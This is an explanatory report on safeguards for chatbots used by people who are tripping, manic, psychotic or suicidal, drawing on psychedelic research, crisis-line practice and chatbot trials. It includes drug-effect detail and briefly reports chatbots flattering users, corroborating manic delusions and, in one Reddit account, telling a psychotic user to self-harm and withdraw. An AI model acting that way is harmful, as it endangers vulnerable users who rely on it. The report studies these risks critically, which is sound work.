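# Safeguards for conversational AI used by people in crisis or altered states

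## What does a trip sitter, a crisis companion or an integration aid do?

Some people use chatbots in altered states, which are marked temporary changes in perception, mood or thinking that can come from a drug, mania, psychosis, lack of sleep or intense meditation. A user on a psychedelic drug may want a trip sitter, a sober person who stays nearby to keep them safe and calm. Someone who is panicking or has suicidal thoughts may want a crisis companion to talk to. Others want help with integration, which means making sense of a psychedelic experience and acting on it in the days, weeks or months afterward. People did these jobs before chatbots did, and any safeguard for a chatbot has to start from what those people do.

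### What the drugs do, and for how long

*A landscape analysis of psychedelic facilitation training in the US* defines psychedelics as drugs that briefly and profoundly change sensation, perception, thought and emotion. The best known are LSD and psilocybin, the active substance in "magic mushrooms". Sights and sounds grow more intense, and the sense of being a separate self can weaken or vanish, which *Trip killers* and much of the literature call ego dissolution. The drugs also affect judgement, though less visibly. In *Psychedelic Harm Reduction and Integration*, Gorman, Nielson and colleagues (2021) describe them as amplifying whatever is already in the mind and increasing magical thinking. Insights also feel more meaningful than they would sober, though this feeling is not evidence that they are right.

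In *Comparative acute effects of mescaline, lysergic acid diethylamide, and psilocybin*, Ley, Holze and colleagues (2023) gave LSD and psilocybin to the same 32 healthy volunteers in separate sessions. They found no difference in the kind of experience, but psilocybin lasted 4.9 hours on average and LSD 8.2. The range matters more to a sitter than the average. Psilocybin lasted from 2.6 to 10 hours and LSD from 4.3 to 19, so a friend who sets aside a working day for an LSD trip could run out of time hours before it ends.

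MDMA, or ecstasy, mostly changes how people feel about each other. It brings well-being, empathy, trust and closeness, and it raises pulse and blood pressure. In a trial with 23 volunteers, the effects lasted 4.1 hours on average (Straumann, Vizeli and colleagues, 2025, *Acute effects of MDMA, MDA, lysine-MDMA, and lysine-MDA*). People can also become less aware of their own bodies. The physician Siddiqi writes in *Harm Reduction and Safety in Recreational Psychedelic Use* that dancers on MDMA may fail to rest or cool down when they need to.

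Ketamine, an anaesthetic that doctors also use to treat depression, distorts people's sense of their body, space and time and detaches them from themselves and their surroundings. Patients in *Patients’ Voices on Ketamine for Treatment-Resistant Depression* described anything from euphoria to panic. Ketamine is the shortest-acting of the four. *Intranasal Ketamine for Depression in Adults* reports that after a nasal dose the detachment peaks at 30 to 40 minutes and passes within two hours. But Siddiqi notes that memory problems can last for hours or days, so a person who feels back to normal may still be unfit to drive or make decisions. All these times come from known amounts of pure drug, and street drugs of unknown strength may not match them.

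### A bad trip and other kinds of trouble

Distress is common in psychedelic experiences. *Strategies for resolving challenging psychedelic experiences* used the standard questionnaire on it, which covers grief, physical distress, fear, insanity, isolation, death and paranoia. *Best practices for first psychedelic experiences* (Kruger, Mersereau and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which about half of experienced users had at some time felt panic, despair or the fear that their state would last forever. Fewer had believed they were dead or dying.

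Few of these people end up in hospital. *Adverse experiences resulting in emergency medical treatment seeking* (Kopra, Ferris and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1.0% of 10,293 LSD users in an online survey had sought emergency treatment within a year. Their most common complaints were anxiety, panic and confusion. Most felt normal again within 24 hours, though 11 still had problems after four weeks. The survey would have missed anyone who died or was too ill to answer.

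A medical emergency can begin with the same words as an ordinary trip. Someone who says "I feel strange and I can't think" may just be tripping, or may have a body temperature above 40°C, dangerously low blood sodium, or serotonin syndrome, a drug reaction that combines confusion with overheating and jerking muscles. In *Clinical Approach to Acute Recreational Drug Intoxication in the Emergency Setting*, Bless, Blaser and colleagues (2025) add seizures and dangerous behaviour to these risks. They link dangerous behaviour to more deaths from LSD-like drugs than the direct toxic effect. To check for an emergency, someone has to look at the person, feel their skin and take their temperature.

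Mania is a period of abnormally high or irritable mood, with racing thoughts, great energy and little need for sleep. *Psychedelic-induced hypomania and mania* (Eskinazi, Nasserdine and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, found mood reactions in 5.8% of patients in controlled psilocybin trials for depression and in up to 30% of people with bipolar disorder who used psychedelics on their own. Those figures include milder euphoria and low mood, so they overstate the rate of true mania. Manic symptoms usually passed without lasting illness.

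A person in psychosis loses touch with reality. The 17 cases of schizophrenia-like psychosis in *Adverse psychiatric effects of psychedelic drugs* involved delusions, hallucinations and disordered thought, and five followed a single dose. Case reports can show that this happens, but not how often. During the trip itself, psychosis may be hard to tell from the drug's effects, so the time since the dose is a useful clue. Gorman and colleagues treat insomnia, disorientation, anxiety or depression that outlasts the drug as a reason for further help, but warn clinicians against seeing every difficult week as the start of a severe illness.

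### Set and setting

The same drug can give one person a happy afternoon and another a terrifying one. People usually explain this partly by "set and setting", a phrase from the early 1960s that *Navigating intensive altered states of consciousness* credits to the psychologist Timothy Leary and colleagues. Set is the user's state of mind, including mood, expectations, intentions and history. Setting is the surroundings, including the room, the noise and the other people, whom some writers call the "cast".

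In the LSD survey, users who had sought emergency care most often blamed a poor setting or mindset. They were explaining a bad experience after the fact, and most of them already knew the theory that setting and mindset shape a trip, so their answers are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, nearly every practice of human sitters rests on that theory. It also implies that a chatbot used during a trip is part of the setting, and arguably a participant.

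### The sitter

The Zendo Project, an American group that trains volunteers to support people through difficult trips, teaches four principles. The first is to make a safe space by moving the person somewhere warm and quiet and offering water and blankets. The second is "sitting, not guiding", which means staying calm and present and letting the experience take its own course. The third, "talk through, not down", means helping the person feel what they are feeling without trying to shut it off. The fourth is to treat a difficult experience as one that may prove worthwhile.

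Much of a trip sitter's work involves no talking, including keeping the user physically safe. Siddiqi writes that most deaths linked to ketamine are accidents, so someone sober should stay for as long as the user is intoxicated. Siddiqi also advises keeping naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdose, within reach in case the drug contains an opioid. In one survey of psilocybin users that Siddiqi cites, a quarter had a guide or sitter, but only 2.7% had one who was trusted, sober and experienced.

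A trip sitter may need more than sobriety. *Are you tripping comfortably* reports that some users valued trust and familiarity with psychedelics more, and said that a sober person who cannot understand their state may cause trouble. These views are about comfort and don't show who would cope better with a seizure.

Fireside Project, an American nonprofit, does part of the job by telephone, using volunteers with 50 hours of training. In Pleet, White and colleagues (2023), *Reducing the Harms of Nonclinical Psychedelics Use Through a Peer-Support Telephone Helpline*, 65.9% of the 848 callers who answered a survey said the conversation had eased their distress, and 12.5% said they might otherwise have called 911. Only a fifth of those surveyed replied, there was no comparison group, and one author works for the helpline. The survey is still decent evidence that a trained person on the phone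 can do much of a sitter's calming work. About 40% of the callers who were mid-trip had taken the drug alone, so they had nobody with them to do the parts of a sitter's job that can't be done by phone.

### The crisis-line worker

The main crisis line in the United States is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, a network of centres that people can call, text or message. A worker has to find out how immediate the danger is. Mental Health Minnesota's *988 policies and procedures* set out levels of risk: suicidal thoughts without a plan, a plan without immediate intent, and an attempt that is under way or likely soon.

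The worker then tries to involve the caller in securing their own safety. Often the two write a safety plan, a list of steps the caller can take if the crisis returns. Two-thirds of callers reported making a plan for later crises, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). They said more often than callers without a plan that the line had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. Callers who are able to plan may already have been in less danger, so the plan can't be assumed to explain the whole difference.

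Escalation means moving from conversation to stronger help, such as a relative, a clinician or an ambulance. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* (2024) allows counsellors to send emergency services without the caller's agreement only as a last resort, when someone at imminent risk cannot or will not act to stay safe, or when an attempt has already begun. In those cases, counsellors must send them. 988 Lifeline reports that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services. A centre that Pew Charitable Trusts (2022) interviewed gave a figure of about 7%, which included visits by mobile crisis teams of mental health professionals as well as by police. That centre's counsellors stay on the line throughout the call, which is close to a warm handoff, where the first helper stays until the next one has taken over.

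### The integration therapist

An integration therapist works with a patient before and after the trip, but not during it. In the model that Gorman and colleagues propose, the first sessions cover the patient's psychiatric history, their reasons for wanting the drug, its effects and risks, and the conditions or medicines that could make it unsafe for them. The therapist neither encourages nor discourages use unless harm looks likely. The therapist and patient also plan the return to ordinary life, including time to rest, ways for the patient to calm themselves, and signs that they need more help.

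After a trip, the therapist asks open questions and avoids interpreting the experience, on the view that unsolicited advice gets in the way of the patient's own understanding. But patients sometimes come out of a trip ready to quit a job, and the therapist should help them think through the consequences before they act. The therapist also has to notice when distress has become a psychotic episode. Someone has to schedule aftercare, the planned follow-up that includes checks for delayed harm.

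Little is known about how well any of this works. The paper acknowledges a "dearth of empirical evidence". Two of its authors co-founded Fluence, which trains therapists in the field.

### What takes more than words

Explaining a drug's effects, reassuring a frightened person, asking about suicidal plans and drawing out the meaning of an experience mainly require skilled use of language. Other tasks require seeing or hearing the person. A sitter can see that someone has stopped sweating or has wandered towards the road, and a telephone worker can at least hear slurred speech or a long silence. Fetching water, taking away car keys and giving naloxone require someone to be physically present. Diagnosis and prescribing require a licence, and supervised drug sessions add trained staff and medical cover.

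Anyone can say "call an ambulance", but a crisis centre can get one sent even when the caller refuses. On its *Research and Evaluation* page, 988 Lifeline tells centres to set up formal working relationships with mobile crisis and emergency services so that they can do this.

### How a chatbot produces its replies

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it further on examples and ratings of good answers to make its responses helpful in conversation, but a fluent response can still be wrong.

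At each turn, the app typically sends the model one long text containing the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, in that order. The instructions set the chatbot's tone and limits, and the user usually cannot see them. A chatbot's "memory" is mostly notes or extracts from earlier chats that the app adds to this text. So the model has the time of the dose only if the user mentioned it, and the present time only if the app supplies it. In a very long conversation, the early part may be cut or summarized, and the mention of a heart condition in the first hour can be lost. Most chatbots also act only when they receive a message, so they do nothing if the user falls silent.

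Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror its users, even when doing so misleads them or works against their interests. It comes partly from training, since people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In small talk it is only irritating, but it can reinforce a delusion.

Products differ in what their makers have built around the model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots. A persona is a set of instructions that anyone can write for such a model. A chatbot instructed to be a gentle, experienced trip sitter will talk like one, but the underlying model is the same and gains no new abilities. Wellness apps offer company, meditation or help with mood, and their makers generally avoid claiming to treat an illness. Makers of clinical tools do make medical claims, so in many countries they need evidence and a regulator's approval.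 A purpose-built chatbot is designed or configured for a single use. It could be a persona, a wellness app or a clinical tool, so users can't tell from the label how carefully anyone has tested it.

### The tasks side by side

| Task | Who does it | What it needs | What a text or voice chatbot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain effects and risks beforehand | Sitter, integration therapist | Words, accurate knowledge | Explain at any hour, sometimes with errors |
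| Check for contraindications | Therapist, clinician | Questions, records, sometimes an examination | Ask, but not examine or verify |
| Arrange a calm room, water, blankets | Sitter | Hands | Suggest it |
| Keep quiet watch for hours | Sitter | Senses, presence | Very little: most products wait for a message |
| Calm fear or panic | All of them | Words, tone | Offer reassurance and grounding exercises |
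| Notice overheating, a seizure or failing breath | Sitter, clinician | Sight, touch, a thermometer | Work from what the user reports or a microphone picks up |
| Keep someone out of danger, give naloxone | Sitter | Hands | Tell the user or a bystander what to do |
| Judge how close a suicide attempt is | Crisis-line worker | Questions, trained judgement | Ask the questions; its judgement needs testing |
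| Write a safety plan | Crisis-line worker | Words, a willing caller | Help draft it, but not see whether the user follows it |
| Send help without consent | Crisis-line worker | A location, authority, ties to local services | Show a number, unless the provider has built a link to people who can act |
| Stay until the next helper takes over | Crisis-line worker, sitter | Contact with both sides | Keep replying, without being able to confirm who has arrived |
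| Diagnose or treat mania or psychosis | Clinician | A licence, an examination | Describe warning signs and urge the user to seek care |
| Draw out meaning, slow down rash decisions | Integration therapist | Words, restraint, willingness to disagree | Ask open questions, with a pull towards agreement |
| Check on the person days later | Integration therapist | Initiative, a record of what happened | Follow up only if the product stores notes and sends reminders |

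## Who turns to chatbots in these states, and does it help them?

People already use chatbots for several of these jobs. A few have described using one while tripping, and far more use them while depressed, panicking or suicidal. The evidence on psychedelic use is little more than a handful of interviews with journalists. The evidence on mental health includes company statistics, surveys and some trials, but hardly any of it comes from people in the middle of a crisis.

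### Tripping with a chatbot

The best-known case is Peter, a student in Canada whom MIT Technology Review interviewed in 2025. Two years earlier, at a low point, he took a very large dose of magic mushrooms at home with ChatGPT for company. About half an hour in, he panicked and typed that he had taken too much. ChatGPT replied that the effects would pass and suggested that he breathe deeply, move to a different room and listen to a playlist it had put together for him beforehand. He calmed down. Al-Sibai recounts in *People Are Taking Massive Doses of Psychedelic Drugs* that Peter later imagined himself as an all-seeing "higher consciousness beast" outside reality. He looked back on the experience as transformative.

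Peter found the reassurance and the music helpful, and a human sitter might have offered both. ChatGPT correctly told him that the effects would pass, but it could not have ruled out a medical emergency from his typed words alone.

That year, Trey, a first responder from Atlanta, told Wired that his craving for alcohol went away after he took a large dose of LSD with an app called Alterd as his trip sitter. He had quit drinking after 15 years of alcoholism and was struggling to stay sober.

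Alterd is essentially a diary in which users choose their current state, such as sober or meditating, and record their thoughts. Its founder, Sam Suchin, used to take copious notes whenever he was in an altered state and found them useful afterwards, according to The Microdose's *Journaling through the trip*. According to the App Store listing, the app's AI analyses these entries to help with personal growth and integration. That could well be useful to someone trying to stay off alcohol. It is much less clear what the app adds during the trip, and we can't use Trey's account to separate its effect from that of the LSD or the months he had already spent sober.

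Other people use chatbots made for tripping, such as TripSitAI and The Shaman, both named by Al-Sibai. According to MIT Technology Review, The Shaman runs on ChatGPT with a persona its designer describes as an old Native American spiritual guide.

Some writers have tested ChatGPT as a guide for psychedelic trips. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Be My Psychedelic Guide, Here's What Happened*, Connell (2023) took LSD with his partner and best friend to see whether ChatGPT could guide him. For *This Is Your Brain on Drugs…and ChatGPT*, Maravelias asked ChatGPT to act as a sitter for a mushroom trip. It gave standard advice about setting an intention, making a safe space and grounding oneself if things got too intense. It mentioned the need for a human in the room only when he asked about the harms of relying on AI. This was a single exchange with a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but someone about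 to take a drug may never ask about those harms, and so may not get that warning.

Nobody has measured how common any of this is. No survey, in 2026 or earlier, seems to have asked psychedelic users whether they talk to chatbots. RAND's *U.S. Psychedelic Use and Microdosing in 2025* estimates that about 11 million American adults used psilocybin in the past year, many of whom took only microdoses, which are small fractions of a full dose. If one in a hundred of these users talked to chatbots, that would be 110,000 people a year, but that rate is a guess.

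Surveys of how many psychedelic users have a sitter give a rough idea of how many might want a substitute. In *The helioscope effect*, 63.2% of 468 psychedelic users had a sitter for at least part of the trip they described. That is far more than the quarter of psilocybin users in the survey that Siddiqi cites, probably because the two surveys reached different kinds of users. Even by the higher figure, more than a third had no sitter at any point.

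### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

The largest numbers on crisis use come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups can overlap.

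As a share of all use, such conversations are "extremely rare", as OpenAI says. But ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people, the figure the Pulitzer Center gives, and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, but it gives no new rates. At the earlier rates, that would be roughly 630,000 and 1.35 million people, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the rates had changed.

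To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and looked for those signs in real conversations. But when a condition is rare, a detector that is nearly always right can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. A rate of 0.07% is 7 users in every 10,000. If the system wrongly flagged just 4 healthy users in every 10,000, more than half of those 7 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it must accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it did not publish an error rate.

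Other errors make the count too low. The suicide figure for users includes only explicit signs, so it leaves out anyone who merely hints. It also covers only one week. If different people are in trouble each week, the number over a year could be many times larger. The Pulitzer Center reports that the company has since said its estimates may change significantly.

The figures are still good evidence that a very large number of people talk to ChatGPT when they are seriously unwell, but they don't show that ChatGPT made anyone unwell. They also don't show how many people were on drugs. OpenAI did not publish a separate count for drug use, and someone who is tripping may type much the same things as someone who is psychotic.

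### How many people use chatbots for mental health

People use chatbots for ordinary emotional support much more commonly than for help in a crisis. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that a third of people in a British survey had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The same year, 37% of adults told the charity Mental Health UK that they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing.

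American surveys have mostly asked young people. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, 12% of teenagers said they had got emotional support from a chatbot. Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Data* (2026) reports that 10% of teenagers and young adults use AI at least weekly to talk through something emotional or for mental health support. A study in JAMA Pediatrics found a figure of nearly one in five, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *A new study found 1 in 5 teenagers are turning to ChatGPT*, but it asked about seeking guidance when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which many people who do it would not call mental health support. The differences between these surveys probably reflect wording and age groups more than real disagreement.

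Use is higher among people who already have a diagnosis or think they should have one. The training institute Sentio surveyed 499 American adults who had used chatbots and reported a mental health condition, and 49% of them used chatbots for mental health support, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. Since everyone in the survey already used chatbots, the share among all Americans with a mental health condition must be lower. There is less information on patients in treatment. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the field still lacked a realistic picture of how people with mental disorders use these chatbots. They set out to get one from patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital.

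### Why people choose a chatbot

Cost is the most obvious reason people turn to chatbots. In the Sentio survey, 70% of those who used them for support gave affordability as a reason. Oregon lets adults take psilocybin legally under supervision, but Al-Sibai reports that a single session with a licensed practitioner there costs between $1,500 and $3,200. ChatGPT has a free version. Outside the few states with legal programmes, finding a professional sitter "can be next to impossible", according to GreenState's *AI is guiding psychedelic trips*. Some patients can get ketamine to take at home, though this raises its own supervision problems.

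Even more of them, 90%, mentioned accessibility. A chatbot responds at three in the morning, when a therapist is asleep and a friend may not pick up. An LSD trip that starts after lunch may still be going then. Fireside Project's phone line is also free and is staffed by people, but callers have to know it exists.

Many people also find it easier to tell a machine something shameful. In the JAMA Pediatrics study, 63% of the young people who turned to chatbots had told nobody they were doing so. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who kept her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her best friend and her therapist but confided them to ChatGPT before her death. Without ChatGPT, she might have told no one, or having somewhere to put those thoughts may have made it easier to hide them from people who could have acted. One case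 can't show which is true, and the surveys don't cover this question.

Drug users may also choose a chatbot because they fear being found out. LSD and psilocybin are illegal in most places, and someone who calls an ambulance may worry that the police will come too. Trey asked Wired not to print his real name because of his job. We don't know how many people choose a chatbot for this reason, but those who do may be less safe than they think. GreenState warns that chatbot conversations are not confidential in the way that therapy is, and that a court could demand them.

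### What users say about the benefits

Most people who use chatbots for support say that it helps. *"It happened to be the perfect thing"* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT for their mental health. The participants described a place to talk without being judged, useful advice (particularly about relationships) and comfort after trauma or loss. Some also said that the chatbot's safety messages had felt like a rejection when they were most vulnerable. This complaint matters because a safeguard can't protect people who stop using the chatbot because of it.

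The interviews show what kinds of help people feel they get, but not how often they get it, since people who had a good experience are more likely to volunteer to talk about it. Mental Health UK's larger survey is somewhat better evidence of frequency. About two-thirds of the chatbot users in that survey found the chatbot beneficial, while roughly one in ten said it had given them harmful information about suicide.

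Posts on Reddit vary just as widely. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) quotes a person who can't afford therapy and says that ChatGPT "has helped me a lot". Another user describes talking to a Character.AI bot during psychotic episodes. The bot fed the user's delusions and told them to self-harm and withdraw from other people, and the user felt unable to stop talking to it. The researchers labeled both users as having a strong bond with the chatbot, so feeling close to a chatbot is not a sign that it is helping.

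Reports from people who were tripping are also hard to interpret, because psychedelics heighten the sense of meaning, and this could easily extend to whatever a chatbot says. A user who rates the conversation as profound may be rating the drug's effect. Chatbots may also be poorly suited to supporting someone through a trip because they can only talk, and a psychotherapist quoted by GreenState says that good psychedelic therapy involves as little talking as possible.

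### The Therabot trial

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a purpose-built chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College trained on therapy conversations written with clinicians' help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list, with access after the study.

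Among participants with depression, scores on a 0-to-27 symptom questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. The 3.5-point difference is Therabot's effect, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. The 51% average reduction in depression symptoms that Dartmouth publicized includes the improvement that people would have made anyway. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. The benefits were still present four weeks after the main treatment period.

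This is a good result, and enthusiasm from a few satisfied users is unlikely to explain it. But the waiting list is a weak comparison, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people with a new app expect to feel better and have something to do every day. We can't tell from the trial whether Therabot works better than a workbook, a human therapist or ordinary ChatGPT.

In the Therabot trial, staff also read the conversations after the messages had gone out. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. So the trial tested a chatbot under human supervision, and 28 interventions among 106 users is not trivial. Someone using a general-purpose chatbot has no such backup unless the company has built it.

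Other trials provide similar but weaker evidence. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pooled 15 randomized trials in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents*. Chatbots reduced depression and distress but did not clearly improve overall wellbeing. Most were older and simpler than today's chatbots.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results for ChatGPT. In this four-week trial of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Heavy use may not be the cause, since lonely people may use it more. But nothing in the study suggests that Therabot's benefits automatically carry over to a general-purpose chatbot.

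### Why these trials don't cover people in crisis

The Therabot team excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and did not test anyone during a drug trip. This was reasonable, because it would be hard to justify giving an experimental chatbot to someone in danger. But it means the trial did not include the people this report is about.

A chatbot that helps moderately depressed people may not help severely ill people even more. A withdrawn, hopeless person may benefit from a warm voice that takes their ideas seriously and encourages them to act. But a manic person already has too many ideas and too much confidence, and the same encouragement could make things worse. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a case where this seems to have happened.

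The trial was also too small to rule out rare cases of serious harm, even among the kinds of people it included. If one user in a hundred came to serious harm, a trial with 106 users would still have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no such case. At that rate, 10,000 out of a million users would be seriously harmed.

Finally, the trial's main results are average symptom scores after four and eight weeks, which are the wrong measure for an emergency. Someone who is tripping alone or close to a suicide attempt needs to get through the next few hours, and a chatbot could improve the average score while failing badly during those hours.

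## What safety standards does psychedelic therapy use, and how well founded are they?

Supervised psychedelic therapy focuses on the hours when the drug is active, which the chatbot trials leave out. Research teams have run these sessions under written rules for decades, and offering a chatbot as a trip sitter means doing without most of those rules. Some of the rules are supported by decent data, while others are based on the judgement of careful people.

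Many trials start from the guidelines in *Human Hallucinogen Research* (Johnson, Richards and Griffiths, 2008). The paper treats overwhelming distress as a bigger concern than poisoning, because distress can lead someone to act dangerously, such as by walking out of the building. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, finalized its own guidance on psychedelic trials in July 2026. Oregon and Colorado license psilocybin services outside the medical system, under their own rules.

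### Before the dose

Screening means checking before a session for conditions, medicines or circumstances that make it unsafe. In *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, a Swiss trial with 16 healthy volunteers, screening each person took one to two hours with a physician and another hour in a psychiatric interview. The team excluded people who were pregnant or ill, and anyone who had a history of psychosis or a serious mood disorder, or a parent, sibling or child with one. Johnson and colleagues also exclude people with high blood pressure, because psychedelics raise blood pressure.

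Those who pass go on to preparation. At Johns Hopkins University, where the 2008 guidelines come from, this took about eight hours over four meetings. Volunteers learned what the drug might do. The meetings were also meant to build trust with the monitor, a trained person who observes the volunteer throughout the drug session, because a frightened volunteer will more easily accept reassurance from someone they already know.

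Consent has to be given while the person is sober, because someone under the drug's influence may agree to things they would refuse the next day. In its draft guidance, *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023), the FDA recommends that the consent form warn of changes in perception and judgement that last for hours, and of "increased vulnerability and suggestibility".

Touch is the hardest case. Holding a hand can calm a terrified person, so the patient and monitors agree beforehand on what touch is welcome and how to stop it. Oregon requires written consent in advance and limits supportive touch to hugs and to hands placed on the client's hands, feet or shoulders. It makes sense to let the client withdraw consent during the session but not extend it.

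### During the session

The 2008 guidelines call for a comfortable room, more like a living room than a hospital ward, and at least two people to monitor the volunteer. The volunteer usually lies on a couch with eyeshades on and music playing.

The FDA is more specific about the monitors' qualifications. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Clinical Trial Design for Psychedelic Drug Development* (2026), the lead monitor should have graduate-level professional training and an independent licence in psychotherapy. Baker Donelson's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Psychedelic Drugs for Clinical Investigations* (2026) adds that the assistant monitor should have a nursing or bachelor's degree and at least a year of clinical experience in a licensed mental health setting. Unless the lead monitor is a physician, an on-call physician must be able to reach the site within 15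 minutes.

The draft listed professions that would qualify for the lead role, from psychiatrists to marriage therapists. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Psychedelics* that the FDA dropped the list after commenters asked for a wider range, but kept the underlying requirement. All of this is advice, since the FDA uses "should" for recommendations, but few companies would ignore it because the agency can halt a trial that exposes people to unreasonable risk.

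For most of those hours, the monitors give non-directive support. They let the patient's attention follow its own course, without choosing topics or explaining what a vision means. If the patient becomes frightened, a monitor may remind them that they have taken a drug and that it will wear off, offer a hand if they agreed on that beforehand, and encourage them to face the fear instead of fighting it. This approach is close to the Zendo Project's "sitting, not guiding", and it also keeps monitors from planting their own interpretations in a suggestible patient.

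If reassurance fails and the patient is in danger, the team can use rescue medication. Johnson and colleagues prefer a benzodiazepine sedative, with antipsychotics as the second choice. The decision has to be made by a clinician who can see the patient and knows what else the patient has taken.

### Discharge and follow-up

Patients go home once the effects have passed, normally with a friend or relative, and they don't drive that day. It is not fully settled when they can safely leave. Al-Faruque reports that, in its final guidance, the FDA asks companies to measure patients' orientation, thinking and perception over time to inform advice on discharge and driving. It also asks them to consider a formal driving study. These requests suggest that the FDA doesn't yet have good data on when patients can safely leave or drive.

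The Swiss team saw its volunteers again about a month after the LSD session and contacted them once more at least a year after it. For chronic illnesses such as depression, the FDA recommends measuring the treatment's effect at 12 weeks and typically following patients for 12 months. Follow-up lasts this long because, as a researcher interviewed in *Researchers’ Experiences with IRB Oversight of Psychedelic Research* said, clinicians want to harness the effects that persist after the dose, but these effects "can often be destabilizing".

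Good care and good science conflict here. The 2008 guidelines rely on a trusted monitor whom the patient knows. In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA preferred that someone other than the session monitor provide the later therapy, because a monitor can usually guess who got the real drug and may treat those patients differently. This protects the trial's result from bias, but the patient has to start again with someone new.

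### Where the states depart from the trials

Oregon's licensed services broadly resemble clinical trials, with a preparation session, a drug session and integration afterwards, but the details differ a great deal.

| | Clinical trial | Oregon psilocybin service |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | People who meet the trial's criteria after medical and psychiatric examination | Adults aged 21 or over who complete an information form and have no listed exclusion |
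| Who watches | Two monitors for the whole session | A licensed facilitator, who may have several clients in a group |
| Training | Graduate training and a licence for the lead monitor | 120 hours of teaching, 40 hours of practice and an exam |
| Medical cover | A physician on site or within 15 minutes | No physician required |
| Leaving early | Monitors discourage it and may medicate in an emergency | Clients must stay at the centre until the session ends |
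| Afterwards | Scheduled checks, often for a year | An optional integration session |

The training figures come from *The Perilous Policy of Oregon's Psilocybin Services*, which criticizes the scheme. Only four of the 120 teaching hours cover science, and 12 cover safety and ethics. Still, the full training lasts 160 hours, more than three times what a Fireside Project volunteer receives.

Group sessions differ most from trial practice. According to Oregon Health Authority's *Group Administration Sessions*, one facilitator may supervise up to 25 clients if they all take the smallest amounts, and the required ratio depends on the largest amount anyone in the group takes. That may be reasonable for a barely noticeable dose, but trials use two monitors for one patient. Other Oregon rules are as strict as a trial's. Clients can't leave during the session (Oregon Psilocybin Services, 2024), and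 the Oregon Health Authority requires a facilitator to accompany anyone who steps out of the room, even to use the toilet.

Colorado requires somewhat more training, with 150 hours of teaching, 40 of supervised practice and 50 of consultation with experienced practitioners. It also has a separate licence for clinical facilitators, who already hold a healthcare licence and are allowed to treat medical conditions. But it permits some sessions in private homes, where equipment and a second person to help may be far away.

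Neither state claims to be running a medical treatment, and a healthy adult probably needs fewer safeguards than a severely depressed patient. But many clients come hoping to relieve a diagnosed condition, although no diagnosis is required. The safety record of trials does not automatically apply to them.

Data from Oregon should eventually help show how well founded its standards are. The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 475A — Psilocybin Regulation* requires service centres to collect data and the state to publish some of it, though clients can opt out. Oregon's rules may also change soon, since the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes further rules to implement a law passed that year.

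### How often people come to serious harm

In 1960 the psychiatrist Sidney Cohen surveyed researchers who had given LSD or mescaline to about 5,000 people. Among 1,200 volunteers who were not patients, one had a psychotic reaction lasting more than 48 hours. That volunteer had an identical twin with schizophrenia, so modern screening would have excluded them. Among psychiatric patients, the rate was 1.8 per 1,000. Cohen relied on what researchers chose to report, so the true rates may have been higher.

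*Adverse Events in Studies of Classic Psychedelics* (Hinkle et al., 2024) pooled 214 studies with 3,504 participants and found no serious adverse events in healthy volunteers. Among people who already had a psychiatric or neurological disorder, about 4% had a serious adverse event, such as worsening depression, suicidal behaviour, psychosis or seizures. Some of these events would have happened without the drug, since seriously ill people can get worse in any trial.

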